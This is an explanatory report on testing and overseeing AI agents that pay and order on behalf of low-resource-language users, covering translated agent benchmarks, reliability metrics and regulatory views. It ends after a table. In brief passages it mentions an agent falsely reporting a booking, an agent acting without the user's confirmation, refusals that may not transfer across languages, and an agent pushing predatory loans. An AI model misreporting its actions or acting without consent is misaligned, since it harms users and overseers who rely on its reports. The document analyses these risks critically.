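# Testing and oversight of AI assistant agents for ordinary users in low-resource languages and settings

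## What these assistants do and the conditions they work in

An AI assistant agent is software that operates other software to carry out tasks for a person, such as placing an order, sending a message, filling in a form or making a payment. It takes instructions in ordinary language because it is built on a language model, a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text. Early products mostly suit people with good phones, cheap data and steady connections. They are now reaching people who have none of these, whose language appears little online, and who often cannot check what the software did on their behalf. Testing means finding out before release whether an assistant does what its users ask, and oversight means catching its mistakes once people depend on it.

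### From answering to acting

A chatbot receives a message and replies. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) describes chatbots as working in closed environments, unable to sense or affect anything outside the conversation. Agents can sense and affect things outside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effect and use the feedback to adapt what they do next. The actions can be small. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) mentions fetching information from a website or clicking a button on the user's behalf.

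Researchers define "agent" differently. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, but notes that others require tool use, planning or some control over the order of events. Under the broader definition, a service that answers farmers' questions is an agent. For a person whose money is at stake, the more useful distinction is between software that only answers and software that also acts. She may notice that a price is wrong before she follows bad advice, but she can notice a bad payment only after it has been made. Experts whose views appear in *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, an account of that report by the German research centre DFKI, say that people have less control over an agent's actions, so unreliability can become a major problem.

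Most services now running in poorer settings mainly give advice, but a few also carry out tasks. Xara, a Nigerian assistant that runs inside WhatsApp, sends money at a user's request after the user enters a four-digit PIN. It had 45,000 users ten months after launch, according to Techpoint Africa's *This Nigerian founder got an offer from Elon Musk’s xAI*. It also accepts standing instructions, such as sending a fixed sum to one person every day for four months. These are delegated payments, which an agent makes within set limits under authority the account holder gave in advance. Xara's founder, Sulaiman Adewale, told the outlet that the underlying language models are "unstable and unpredictable" and that building on them requires knowing every way they can break.

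A language model acts through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the values it needs. When a request requires a tool, the model writes a short structured instruction instead of an ordinary reply. To pay a supplier, the instruction might be `send_payment(recipient="Lagos supplier", amount=60000, currency="NGN")`, where `send_payment` is the tool's name and the values in brackets are its arguments. The application runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which then writes a reply in plain language. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling*, the tool returns a temperature of 25 degrees and the model turns it into a sentence about the weather in Paris.

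The model itself never moves money. Aalto University's teaching notes, *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, stress that the model selects the tool, while the application inspects, validates and executes the request. A developer can therefore add checks between the model's output and the bank account that do not depend on the model being right.

A trajectory is the full record of one task: the request, the agent's steps, the tool results and the final reply. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An agent may say "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation, so a tester, and in principle the passenger, has to check the database.

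### Low-resource languages and low-resource settings

The term "low-resource language" has no agreed threshold. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists research that applies it to Chinese, with 1.2 billion speakers, and to Finnish, with about 5 million. In *ABAQUS* (2026), Massoud and Ahmadi searched the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 language-technology papers and found the term applied to 1,073 languages, the smallest of which has a few hundred speakers.

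For testing, a low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or test data, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of `Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) cites Quechua, which has millions of speakers in South America but still lacks the material for building good systems. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in south-western Nigeria, and *NaijaNLP* (2025) surveys it as one of Nigeria's low-resource languages.

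Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource: bodies of text, language models, benchmarks (standard test sets), grammars, dictionaries and translated sentence pairs. Nearly three-quarters of the languages scored below 10. The number of speakers was a poor guide to a language's score, with a rank correlation of only 0.46, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Welsh and Basque score far higher than their number of speakers suggests because institutions and volunteers have worked on them.

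Benchmarks were the scarcest of the six resources. Massoud and Ahmadi counted nine, which together cover only 210 languages. Most test skills such as translation or question answering. MAPS, the only one whose title mentions agents, covers 12 languages. The count excludes resources for a single language family, so it leaves out tests that cover only African languages. Even so, a developer can often claim support for a language that no general test covers.

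Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, a joint article from the Korea AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme, that models cannot yet be systematically tested for safety in most low-resource languages, because a model has to understand a language reasonably well before test prompts in it mean anything. They also say that using AI in these languages can cost up to five times as much as in English. Their evidence is about language models in general, mostly when used to give advice.

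The term "low-resource setting" refers to conditions of use such as cheap or shared phones, costly data, weak connections, low literacy and scarce expert help. Many people in these settings also speak a low-resource language, but the two don't always occur together. A Yoruba-speaking engineer in London speaks a low-resource language but doesn't live in a low-resource setting, and the reverse may be true of an English-speaking trader in a Nigerian village.

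### Amina's shop

*The WhatsApp Test*, by Donner and Dean, describes Amina, who sells printed ankara cloth and ready-made clothes from a small shop in Ibadan, a largely Yoruba-speaking city in Nigeria. She never finished secondary school. She uses WhatsApp to take orders, deal with suppliers in Lagos, and post photographs of new stock to groups of customers. Her phone cost $60, has 2GB of memory, and is shared with her family. She buys data in advance and uses it carefully, and her connection drops during the frequent power cuts. She prefers voice messages and brief phrases to written text. Her experience with scams and impersonators has made her distrust automated systems that she cannot read or verify.

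Amina is a composite persona that Donner and Dean drew from their consultancy Caribou's fieldwork with entrepreneurs in India, Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. They report 7,800 surveys, more than 40 in-depth interviews, and video diaries by eight micro-entrepreneurs. Caribou's *WhatsApp and Women's Livelihoods*, the project's main publication, breaks down the survey total. In June 2025, interviewers surveyed 2,000 adults each in India, Kenya and Nigeria and 1,000 in Pakistan, in local languages that included Yoruba. A further 800 women who already used WhatsApp to earn money, 400 in India and 400 in Kenya, answered a longer questionnaire.

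The fieldwork supports some parts of the portrait better than others. The evidence on data costs is strong, with 53% of Nigerian women without WhatsApp naming them as a barrier. In India, 44% of women with income from self-employment share a phone, but in Kenya and Nigeria the figure is under 30%, so Amina is in a minority in her own country on this point. The evidence on voice is more mixed, since some of the poorer women told Caribou that they avoid voice notes to save data. The Nigerian and Kenyan women in the long interviews were also fairly educated, and 70% had started higher education. Donner and Dean call Amina's difficulties "closer to default conditions for the global majority". That seems fair for most of the difficulties individually, but Donner and Dean give no figure for how many people face all six together.

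This fieldwork studied how people use a messaging app, and none of it tested an agent. It found little AI use, and that use was advisory. In the longer survey, 9% of the Indian women and 3% of the Kenyan women used AI for their business, typically to draft messages or write product captions. Those figures are now eighteen months old.

### One order, six steps

Suppose Amina runs low on blue ankara. She records a voice note in Yoruba asking her assistant to reorder ten pieces from her usual supplier in Lagos and pay him today. The price is ₦60,000. Such an order is plausible. Techsoma Africa describes a business account from Xara for vendors who sell over chat. These vendors now type out prices by hand and switch to a banking app to confirm each payment. There are six steps between Amina's voice note and the supplier receiving his money.

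| Step | What happens | What a mistake looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speech recognition | Software turns the recording into written Yoruba | The number of pieces changes, or the supplier's name comes out as an ordinary word |
| 2. Understanding | The model works out that Amina wants both an order and a payment, and which cloth she means | It treats the message as a question about price |
| 3. Tool choice | The model picks the ordering tool, then the payment tool | It drafts a message to the supplier and places no order |
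| 4. Arguments | The model fills in the supplier, cloth, quantity and amount | The supplier is right, but the amount is last month's price |
| 5. Confirmation | The assistant repeats the order, and Amina accepts or corrects it | She accepts a summary she could not follow |
| 6. Payment and report | The application sends the money, and the assistant tells Amina the result | The connection drops, the assistant reports a failure, and a second attempt pays the supplier twice |

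Some recognition mistakes do more harm than others. If the recogniser fails so badly that the assistant asks Amina to repeat herself, she uses a little more data and loses some patience. But if it produces a fluent sentence with the wrong number in it, she ends up with the wrong quantity of cloth even when every later step runs perfectly.

### How the errors compound

If each of the six steps succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole order succeeds with probability 0.97⁶, or about 0.83, so roughly one order in six goes wrong. The 97% is illustrative, and nobody has measured it for any of the steps. But the calculation shows that a good score on one component is weak evidence that the whole service works well.

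For 97 orders in 100 to go right, each of the six steps has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. One weak step greatly reduces the share of orders that succeed. If speech recognition works 80% of the time and the other five steps stay at 97%, that share falls to 69%.

Amina reorders cloth regularly and needs every order to work. Anthropic recommends measuring this with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k independent attempts. If each order succeeds 83% of the time, four weekly orders in a row all succeed only 48% of the time. A trader who has a bad payment about every other month will probably go back to making the payments herself.

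Real errors are not independent. A noisy recording can cause errors in both the transcript and the assistant's interpretation of it, so failures cluster in the same few orders, and the overall success rate is higher than multiplying the success rates of each step would suggest. But failures may also affect the same few people repeatedly. A speaker of a Yoruba dialect that the recogniser handles badly gets far worse service than average every time.

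Confirmation is also the one step where Amina can correct an earlier mistake, which the multiplication leaves out. If the first four steps are each 97% accurate, about 11 orders in 100 reach her with an error. If she catches half of those, between five and six go on to payment. If the summary arrives as English text she cannot read, she catches none, and her confirmation only lets the assistant proceed.

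### What each step needs

Speech recognition has to work on the Yoruba that customers speak. Donner and Dean ask for systems that cope with the pauses, corrections and informal phrasing of real voice messages. Systems in many languages are not yet close to this. Microsoft's *Advancing AI to meet needs of the global majority*, an account of its work on farming advice in Kenya and India, reports that leading speech models include almost no support for low-resource local languages. The team at Agentpesa, a Nigerian payment app that takes voice commands, told Techpoint Africa for *This AI-powered digital bank is making banking possible* that the software handled Yoruba's dialects poorly, so they combined the dialects into one language. The article gives no error rates, and combining dialects could easily make recognition worse for some speakers than for others. When recognition of a number or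 name is uncertain, the assistant should ask again rather than guess.

To interpret requests correctly, an assistant needs knowledge of local business practices as well as vocabulary. Donner and Dean point out that a system built around Western retail will not correctly interpret how Amina bargains with suppliers or manages customers' credit. For example, "Pay him" might mean paying the full price or only the part she and the supplier agreed on last week.

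The most dependable help with tool choice and arguments comes from the application, outside the model. The application can block payments to anyone who isn't already one of Amina's suppliers, and payments far above the amount of her last order. Each value also has to reach the application in a form it accepts. If Amina names a colour in Yoruba, for example, a product catalogue may need the English name.

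Before Amina confirms, the assistant should give her a short spoken summary in Yoruba, with the supplier, quantity and amount, and an easy way to say no. The summary will use some of the data she is trying to save, but this seems a poor place to save it. The assistant also needs evidence that the person agreeing is Amina. On a shared phone, an unlocked screen is very little evidence of that, and a PIN helps only if the rest of the family does not know it.

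The payment has to survive a power cut. Donner and Dean want systems that do what they can on the phone, queue the remaining tasks, and finish them when the connection returns. But a phone with 2GB of memory cannot run a large language model, and no phone can settle a payment offline, so Amina can realistically expect only that her request will be saved until the connection returns. Each payment should carry a unique reference so that a retry cannot send the money twice. If the price changes while the order is queued, the assistant has to ask her again. Its final message should be based on the payment provider's record, in a form she can tell apart from a scammer's imitation.

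## The main views on how to make such assistants safe to use

People who work on the problem disagree about who should make sure that Amina's order goes right, and at what stage. Most hold some version of one of five views, which come from engineers who build tests, advocates for language communities, development economists and financial regulators. These groups seldom respond to one another, and they often have different products in mind. The engineers write about agents that act, while much of the argument for local tests and for early release began with chatbots that give advice.

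### Carry English tests into other languages

English already has well-established tests for agents, and several teams want to reuse them. In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba produced versions of four existing test suites in 23 languages. The tasks include ordering food, shopping and planning trips, which the agent carries out in simulated shops and booking systems. The tasks and marking criteria stay the same in every language, "enabling controlled comparisons of agent performance". Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 orders in English and 45 of the same orders in Tamil. If the translation is sound, the gap cannot come from harder tasks. If the two tests had been written separately, it could, because one test might be harder.

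Translating an agent test takes more care than translating a list of questions because the parts of the test have to work together. These include a customer's request, a product database, a set of tools, and a program or model that grades the result. If a translator translates the name of a cloth differently in the request and the database, the agent can search correctly but find nothing and fail. Kuang and colleagues therefore use a procedure they call BabelFlow to trace which words have to match before they translate anything.

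In *MAPS* (2025), Hofman, Brokman and colleagues from Fujitsu and the AI company Cohere instead translated only the user's request, into 11 languages, and left the documents and tools in English. They argue that most real systems work this way, and that keeping the evidence and right answers identical makes it easier to isolate the effect of language. They give the example of a bank whose internal agent runs in English, where a customer writing in another language could still set off a wrong transaction. Either design could fit Amina's case, depending on whether her supplier's catalogue is in English.

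Cost is another reason for adaptation. Each task requires many model calls, simulated tools and often a second model to mark the result. Kuang and colleagues kept a random half of the original tasks to save money, but the remaining 699 tasks in 23 languages still make 16,077 test items. With three attempts at each, testing one model takes 48,231 runs. Once the suite exists, though, a team can rerun it on every new model.

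Neither team argues that general models will soon be good enough in every language without special effort. Hofman and colleagues say that good scores on ordinary language tests do not show how an agent will behave, and they want developers to test the whole agent in each language before release. They describe their suite as "an upper bound on agent robustness", because an agent may do worse where the records, rules and tools are local too. Neither suite includes Yoruba, or any African language other than Arabic.

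### Write the tests with people who speak the language

A translated test also reflects the concerns of the place where it was written. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A health test translated from English may leave out the symptoms and care that Indian patients want to know about. Even if all its Hindi is correct, a model could pass without anyone learning how it handles one of the country's major diseases.

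Bhatia and colleagues work at digital-rights and legal research groups in the United States, Europe and India. Their essay came out of a meeting at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where AI developers made a voluntary commitment to evaluate their models in more languages. They worry that companies will treat the commitment as a formality. To test a service that gives reproductive health information in Tagalog, they would use questions that reflect the social barriers people face in the Philippines, because they would learn much less from a general test of Tagalog.

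Bhatia and colleagues want local experts and future users to help design and run the tests. One of their examples is Samiksha, a test suite that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project created with Indian community health workers. The workers told the developers which terms people use and how long they like answers to be. Bhatia and colleagues also want evaluators who are independent of the companies, because some companies' access schemes let them choose who examines their models. They warn that without local expertise from the start, developers may build systems that "mimic the way we talk but don't know what they're saying".

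Their examples all concern advice, but the argument also applies to agents that act. A shopping task translated from English probably has a fixed price and one full payment, so it won't test whether an agent understands that Amina pays half now and the rest once the cloth has sold. The World Economic Forum's *How can we design AI agents for a world of many voices?* describes an imagined case in which a Brazilian woman, panicking about an eviction notice, contacts a financial company in regional, informal Portuguese. The agent misses the urgency and puts her in the general queue. The essay says testers should ask whether an agent's responses are "appropriate, not just correct".

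Locally written tests need evaluators who are hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) says that each language needs people with both native fluency and expertise in the subject. The forum, an industry body of large AI developers, is writing about weapons and hacking, where such people are especially scarce, but a Yoruba payment test would also need someone who knows how market traders do business and how payment software fails.

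### Release narrow tools early and learn from use

A farmer with a diseased crop and no agronomist nearby gains little from a better test of AI assistants that will be ready in two years. The World Bank has made the most prominent case for moving quickly. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, recalls in the foreword to the *World Development Report 2026* (2026) that Britain was about four times richer per person than India when the Industrial Revolution began, and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. Gill concedes that AI could eliminate jobs, deepen dependence on foreign technology and help political repression, but he argues that this list of dangers "only strengthens the case for immediate action."

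The World Bank wants countries to adopt "small AI" first. Two of its officials, Sangbu Kim and Christine Zhenwei Qiang, set out the idea in *Small AI, big impact*. A small AI tool deals with one well-defined local problem, such as a particular crop disease. It runs on an ordinary phone, offline if necessary, and builds on networks that people already use, such as WhatsApp or a register of farmers. Its narrow scope should also make it safer, since a tool that does one thing can go wrong in fewer ways and is easier to check. Ajay Banga, the Bank's president, told NDTV at Davos that "we will lose hearts and minds of emerging markets" if the conversation stays fixed on large Western systems.

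Many of the World Bank's examples keep a trained person between the software and the outcome, such as a nurse who gets help reading a scan. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the press release for the main report, the Bank acknowledges that many pilots are under way and that the harder task is to find out which ones deliver results. It wants governments to start with voluntary industry standards and apply existing law where those fall short.

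The strength of this argument depends on what the assistant does. Without an assistant, people who need advice may get no help at all, but people who need to make payments usually have another way. Amina can already pay her supplier through a banking app, so an agent would only save her time and trouble. The argument is stronger for a trader who cannot read the app and now hands her phone and PIN to a neighbour, because a voice agent with a low spending limit might be safer.

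The Bank is also more cautious than its slogans suggest. For extending medical, legal, educational and farming services, Gill's foreword recommends "predictive AI in back-end functions instead of generative AI at the frontline". That means putting software that makes forecasts for officials, such as early flood warnings, ahead of chatbots for the public. Yet the Bank also supports public farm-advice chatbots in two Indian states. According to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), the next step for one of them is to help farmers fill in benefit forms, which would move it from giving advice to taking action.

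### Put duties and limits on the provider

Consumer-protection and financial-inclusion bodies start from the premise that testing will not remove every error. CGAP, a financial-inclusion partnership housed at the World Bank, points out that several companies may stand behind one financial service, with one controlling the app, another storing the data and a third holding the money. An agent adds the company that supplies the model. When a payment goes wrong, each company can blame the others, and the customer may not know that they exist. In *Innovation for Inclusion*, CGAP sets out the principle that "consumers should not bear the cost of system complexity". It asks regulators to settle who is liable, set enforceable standards of conduct, and require providers to offer an effective way to complain and get redress.

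CGAP says financial education helps but cannot replace consumer protection, and that standalone training rarely changes what people do for long. Its concerns about AI agents include misdirected funds, harmful advice and automated refusals that customers cannot get a person to review. It wants financial authorities to give immediate priority to clear rules on AI-enabled advice and decisions, with enforceable requirements on consent and accountability.

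Robin Newnham of the Alliance for Financial Inclusion (AFI), a network of financial regulators mainly from developing countries, argues that supervisors should act before agents are released. Regulators who protect consumers have relied mostly on remedies after the event, such as complaints procedures. Agents weaken those remedies because harm can happen faster, reach more people and be harder to trace to anyone. Newnham recommends independent validation, supervised trials of risky products and compulsory referral to a human for decisions with serious effects, all in proportion to the risk and to what the supervisor can manage.

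One of Newnham's examples is an agent that offers predatory short-term loans to customers who have overspent. The agent would score perfectly on an accuracy test, because it interpreted the customer correctly and chose the tool its provider intended. Only a rule about what providers may do would stop this. A hard spending limit is attractive for a similar reason, because it applies however the model interprets the customer.

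Lawmakers have only begun to turn these principles into rules. Britain's competition and consumer regulator holds that consumer law covers an AI agent's conduct just as it covers a human's, according to *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer. The law is less certain in the European Union, where *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the European think tank CERRE, finds little guidance on whether the customer, the agent's provider or the seller bears the cost of a mistaken purchase or payment. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), from the American research group FinRegLab, calls for clear responsibility for errors and warns that agents might fail to meet the needs of people on low and moderate incomes.

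Amina lives under none of these legal systems. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Moving Beyond Speculation* warns that generative AI carries particular risks "in thinly regulated settings and low-literacy contexts", where many of these users live. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, is developing global principles on agents, according to its *Artificial Intelligence*. National authorities will still need to enforce those principles, and CGAP acknowledges that many of these authorities have few staff and small budgets. Strict duties could also backfire, because a provider that must handle complaints in Yoruba and refund losses may decide to serve only English speakers.

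### Hold back agents that act

The most restrictive view would allow advice services but keep agents away from payments and official forms until certain conditions are met. Some people would require reliable power, connections and identity systems, and others would require community control over the language data that developers use. It is hard to find a named person or organisation that argues for the whole position, so the case for it has to be put together from the arguments of people who accept parts of it.

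The nearest published statement is *Lost in translation* (2026), an article from Global Voices, an international network of writers. It criticises AI firms for racing ahead while neglecting speakers of low-resource languages, and argues that "it is worth slowing down to consider the broader consequences of their actions". It asks developers to work with those communities and have them review what the models produce. It also cites *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting that developers collect training data from websites in small languages that are full of machine-translation errors. The article discusses language models in general, mostly as tools for answering questions or drafting text, and does not call for withholding agents.

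The World Bank says of AI's benefits, "None of this is possible without first investing in the basics," and lists power, connectivity, skills and institutions among them. It concludes that governments should build these foundations quickly. Someone more cautious could accept the premise but conclude that agents should not handle payments until the foundations are in place. If the connection often drops halfway through an order and a family shares the phone that approves it, an agent will expose its poorest users to losses that better-off users seldom face. An early scandal could also put people off digital payments altogether.

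The argument for community control is based on bargaining power. Speakers of a language can set conditions while a company still needs their recordings, texts and goodwill, but they have much less to bargain with once the product is on sale.

CGAP gives the best reason to doubt that everything must wait. Its programme also includes infrastructure and consumer safeguards, but it says countries can build these at different speeds and start one before finishing another. A blanket delay would also treat very different actions alike. Filling in a form that a clerk will check is far less dangerous than sending money, and a power cut during it does much less damage.

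### Where the views fit together

Many of these views are compatible. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that would gain most from cheap translated tests, accepts that such tests can miss harms with no English equivalent and supports locally written ones. Hofman and colleagues present their translated suite as a first step towards testing in fully local settings. In the Bank's main report, Gill calls AI "unusually sensitive to context" and makes adaptation to local languages and institutions the centre of the strategy. CGAP wants regulators "not to slow innovation but to shape it".

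A Nigerian provider could follow most of this advice at once. If a translated test existed in Yoruba, the provider could run it to find out whether the agent performs much worse in Yoruba than in English. It could then ask traders like Amina to write tasks about credit, bargaining and part payment. It could release the advice features first and add payments later, with a low limit and a promise to refund money lost through the agent's mistakes.

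These views conflict when money or time is short. A budget that covers a translated test in 20 languages may pay for a good locally written test in only one or two. The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers, with full coverage for high-priority languages and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. This is practical given that there are some 7,000 languages, but it gives the least coverage to the people who most need local tests. Learning from use also means that early users encounter the errors first. The World Bank would start with voluntary standards, while CGAP wants rules that authorities can enforce. This difference may determine whether a user recovers money that went to the wrong account.

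### The questions on which they part

Seven questions divide these views, and evidence could help to settle each of them.

1. **Do English tests still work after translation?** The Alibaba and Fujitsu teams think careful adaptation keeps a test useful. Bhatia and colleagues think that translation alone leaves out much of what local users need.
2. **How do agents fail when the request is not in English?** If they mostly misunderstand the request, better general models may be the remedy. If they understand it but write faulty tool calls, checks in the application may help more.
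3. **How much do voice, noise and weak connections add?** Supporters of small AI expect good design to cope with cheap phones and poor networks. The case for holding agents back assumes that for payments it cannot.
4. **Does safe behaviour carry over between languages?** A model that refuses to help with a fraud in English may agree to it in Yoruba. If refusals don't carry over, safety work done in English will leave other users exposed.
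5. **Can machines grade and monitor agents in these languages?** Cheap testing across many languages depends heavily on LLM judges. Advocates of local tests want speakers of the language to do more of the judging.
6. **Can users supervise an agent, and who bears the loss when they can't?** Early release relies partly on people noticing mistakes. CGAP and its allies would protect users who do not notice.
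7. **What do services already in use show about early release?** The World Bank points to farm advice and other working tools. Most of them only give advice, so it is uncertain how much they can tell anyone about agents that spend a user's money.

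## Whether English tests can be carried into other languages

### How an agent test works

A developer can test a chatbot by sending it questions and marking the replies, but a test of an agent must also include a small working copy of the business the agent serves, so that it has something to act on. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes two such copies, a shop and an airline, and later teams have extended the design to other languages.

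The shop has a written policy and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, with 15 tools for reading or changing the database. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save.

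When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left. In Mei's case, the only change should be the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can get there by any route, and it scores either 1 or 0. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability because the database check determines whether a task succeeded without relying on anyone's opinion.

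This works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely solved, in case the instruction was ambiguous. They acknowledge that checking the outcome can still miss bad behaviour, since an agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm gets full marks. A test for Amina's assistant should therefore also search the trajectory for her agreement to the payment.

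### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model's output varies from run to run, so testers repeat each task. Pass^1 is the average success rate on a single attempt, while pass^k measures how often an agent succeeds in all k attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate its chance of succeeding in all k attempts as C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k), which is the number of ways to choose k successful trials divided by the number of ways to choose any k trials. They then average this estimate over all the tasks.

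Here is an invented example with three tasks and four trials of each:

| Task | Successes in 4 trials | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the same cloth | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change the delivery address | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pay half now and half later | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.67** | **0.50** | **0.33** |

Many papers instead report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. In this example, pass@2 is 0.83, while pass^2 is 0.50. Pass@k suits programmers, who can discard failed attempts, but it doesn't suit Amina's case because she cannot undo a payment to the wrong supplier.

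In 2024 the model GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%. The agent was therefore much more reliable on some tasks than on others, and a provider can learn a good deal by finding out which.

### Simulated customers and real ones

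Using a model to play the customer makes a test easy to repeat, but the model may not behave like the people who will use the product. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the τ-bench retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent, and compared the results with those from simulated customers at six levels of difficulty. Success rates with real and simulated customers differed by an average of 17.6 points for Nigerian participants, compared with 13.0 points for young white Americans who speak standard English. The simulated customers were also more polite and asked more questions than the real ones. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's score by up to nine points.

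*VitaBench* (2025), a test of food delivery, travel and similar services, reports a more reassuring result. Two annotators read 100 conversations, and the simulated customer scored 9.48 out of 10 for keeping to its instructions. The two findings are compatible, because a simulated customer can follow its instructions closely and still write nothing like a trader in Ibadan. Everyone in the four-country study wrote in English, and I expect the mismatch to be larger in Yoruba.

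### What goes wrong when each part is translated separately

The simplest way to make a Yoruba version of such a test is to translate each part in turn. If names then don't match across the parts, both the agent's search and the checker can go wrong. For example, if the expected final order still says "blue ankara" in English, the checker records a failure in Yoruba even when the agent browses the Yoruba catalogue and orders the right cloth.

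In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), who work at the translation company LILT, found many faults of this kind in the Fujitsu team's machine translation of GAIA. GAIA is a set of research questions that agents answer by searching the web and reading files. In one Arabic task, the right answer was CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba, but the translation had turned it into the word for a lion cub. A German chess question still expected "Rd5", although German players write "Td5" because their word for a rook is *Turm*. Another task meant for German readers was in Italian and included the answer.

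Linguists then reviewed all 165 tasks in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. They changed 81% of the tasks in German and all of them in Hindi. Success rates rose by 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points, depending on the language and the model. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate in Hindi rose from 29.7% to 62.4%. Its rate in English was 79.4%, so the corrections removed about two-thirds of the apparent gap between the two languages.

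That figure probably overstates the harm done by mistranslation alone. The reviewers also moved some tasks to local settings, such as replacing American highways with Korean ones, which may have changed how hard the tasks were. LILT also has a commercial interest in showing that human review is worthwhile. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro changed in 67.9% of tasks where reviewers had flagged a mismatch between question and expected answer, and in 40.6% of those flagged for awkward wording. Many tasks had several faults, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of any one of them, but they suggest that anyone with a small budget would do better to check the answer keys before improving the wording.

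*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate for agents that act by sending emails and changing calendars on a simulated phone. The team, from Meta, machine-translated the tasks into ten languages, using a shared table of names to keep the parts consistent. For Claude Opus 4.7, they attribute 55% of the gap with English to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to the grader. An AI model made these attributions, and human annotators agreed with it on 128 of the 140 cases they checked.

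Translation had made 6.4% of the task and language combinations impossible to solve, and Claude's whole gap between English and the other languages was only about nine points. Most of the damage was in tasks that the agent could do in English but never managed in the other language. Translation caused 59% of those failures, compared with 12% of failures on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeded. A tester who sees a task fail every time in Yoruba should read the translation before blaming the agent.

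### BabelFlow

Kuang and colleagues designed BabelFlow to find these faults before anyone scores an agent. It has five steps:

1. A coding agent reads and runs the original test, lists every piece of text that the test uses, and links the pieces that have to agree.
2. The same agent decides how to treat each piece.
3. A translation model receives only the text that needs translating, and the software puts the results back in their original places.
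4. Three different AI models independently run the old and new versions side by side. They check that the files are complete, names match, meanings survive, and the same actions produce the same results.
5. Human reviewers examine every fault that the models report, discard false alarms and send real faults back for correction. When none are left, they check a random sample of tasks and sign off the new version.

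The second step sorts text into three groups. BabelFlow leaves unchanged anything the software needs in its exact form, such as the tool name `send_payment` or the currency code `NGN`, along with source documents and images that define the task. It translates instructions, policies and descriptions freely, since nothing else has to match their wording. The third group, which includes "blue ankara", covers names of products, cities and weekdays, and any term the grader checks for. BabelFlow gives each of these one translation and reuses it everywhere.

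Kuang and colleagues tried the method on 40 tasks in Chinese. When they translated each piece independently, eight tasks (20%) had broken references, meaning names that no longer matched or pointed to nothing. Reusing one translation for each name cut this to three tasks but used 1.78 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. The full method left one task (2.5%) with broken references and used 3.35 times the original number of tokens. The number of tasks in which the same actions led to different results fell from two to zero.

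Most of the improvement therefore came from the cheaper measure, a shared list of names. The trial was also small and was done in Chinese, which the models handle very well. They may miss more faults in Lao or Burmese.

The evidence on translation quality is weaker for medium- and low-resource languages. In the seven high-resource languages, two human experts scored each sampled text, and the scores averaged 4.28 out of 5. In the other 16 languages, the scores came from a model, GPT-5.6-Sol, and averaged 4.02 for medium-resource languages and 3.91 for low-resource ones. The same model was also one of the three checkers in step four, so it may have missed the same errors twice. Even with an average of 3.91, a few texts could have scored 2, the level at which an error may change what the task requires.

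### Moving one layer at a time

BabelFlow converts a whole test, so a low score in the new language doesn't show which part caused it. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) changes the parts in stages. It adapts 278 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin. In these tasks, agents act on simulated accounts for a shop, an airline and a phone company.

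| Setting | What is in the local language | Mean success (pass^1) | Consistency (pass^3 ÷ pass^1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Nothing | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Interaction | The conversation | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Tools | The tool descriptions | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Full domain | Conversation, tools, rules and database | 0.51 | 0.62 |

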